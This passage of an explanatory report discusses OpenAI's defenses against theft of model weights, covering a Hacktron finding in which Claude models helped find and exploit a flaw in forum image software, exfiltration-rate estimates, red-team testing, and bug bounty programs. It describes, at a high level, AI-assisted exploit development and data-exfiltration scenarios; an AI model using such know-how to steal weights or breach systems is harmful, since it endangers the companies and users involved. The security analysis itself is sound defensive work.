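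The researchers' use of AI also suggests that new models may quickly weaken a layer of security. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw in the image software, but it could not produce an attack that worked reliably on the forum's standard setup. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, released during the project, produced one overnight. A barrier that stops 90% of attempts one month may stop far fewer the next, which would move a developer toward the lower rows of the table above.

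OpenAI confirmed a fix for its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report. That was quick, but whether it was quick enough depends on the other layers of defense. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief could take at most 6.3 GB in that time, or just over 1% of the 500 GB model from the earlier examples.

### How OpenAI tests its defenses

OpenAI also pays for simulated attacks on its own systems. In March 2025 it announced that SpecterOps, which specializes in such attacks, was continuously testing its corporate, cloud and production environments. Testers can look for attack routes that cross several systems, which an audit of one control at a time may miss. OpenAI did not say whether the tests covered its research environment, and it gave no results.

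OpenAI has also worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI presented this as a new kind of collaboration with outside evaluators. The work concerned the safety of the product's users more than the theft of model weights.

The bug bounty program is open to many more people. OpenAI launched it in April 2023 and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek. That month, OpenAI raised the top payment for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000. A year later, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate program to reward reports of abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws.

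OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty payout to $172,000 in November 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. According to Schock (2026) in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, the basic award for exceptional findings is still up to $100,000, as it was in March 2025, and the rest comes from bonuses for quality, loyalty and special campaigns. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex now earn up to $30,000.

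Trent objects that the $6,500 OpenAI paid Hacktron was tiny compared with what a criminal might have paid for the same access. A company does not need to match criminals' prices, because many researchers would never sell to them and a legal payment carries no risk of prison. But a low reward gives skilled people a reason to spend their time elsewhere, so the increase in rewards for critical flaws is useful.

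The program's limits may matter more than its payouts. OpenAI told the Hacktron team that its rules had explicitly excluded the forum and that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. The exclusion is reasonable because another company, Discourse, hosts the forum, and OpenAI can't freely invite strangers to attack someone else's servers. Attackers ignore such rules, though, and shared weaknesses are likely where companies' systems connect.

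OpenAI has since started to address this. On 6 November it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Four days earlier, OpenAI had said it was planning a security "sprint" in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defenses.

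OpenAI could publish some results of these tests after fixing the problems they reveal. It could report how long the testers worked before anyone noticed them, whether they reached a machine that held weights, and how many layers they got through with a single stolen login. The last result would help outsiders judge whether the layers are independent.
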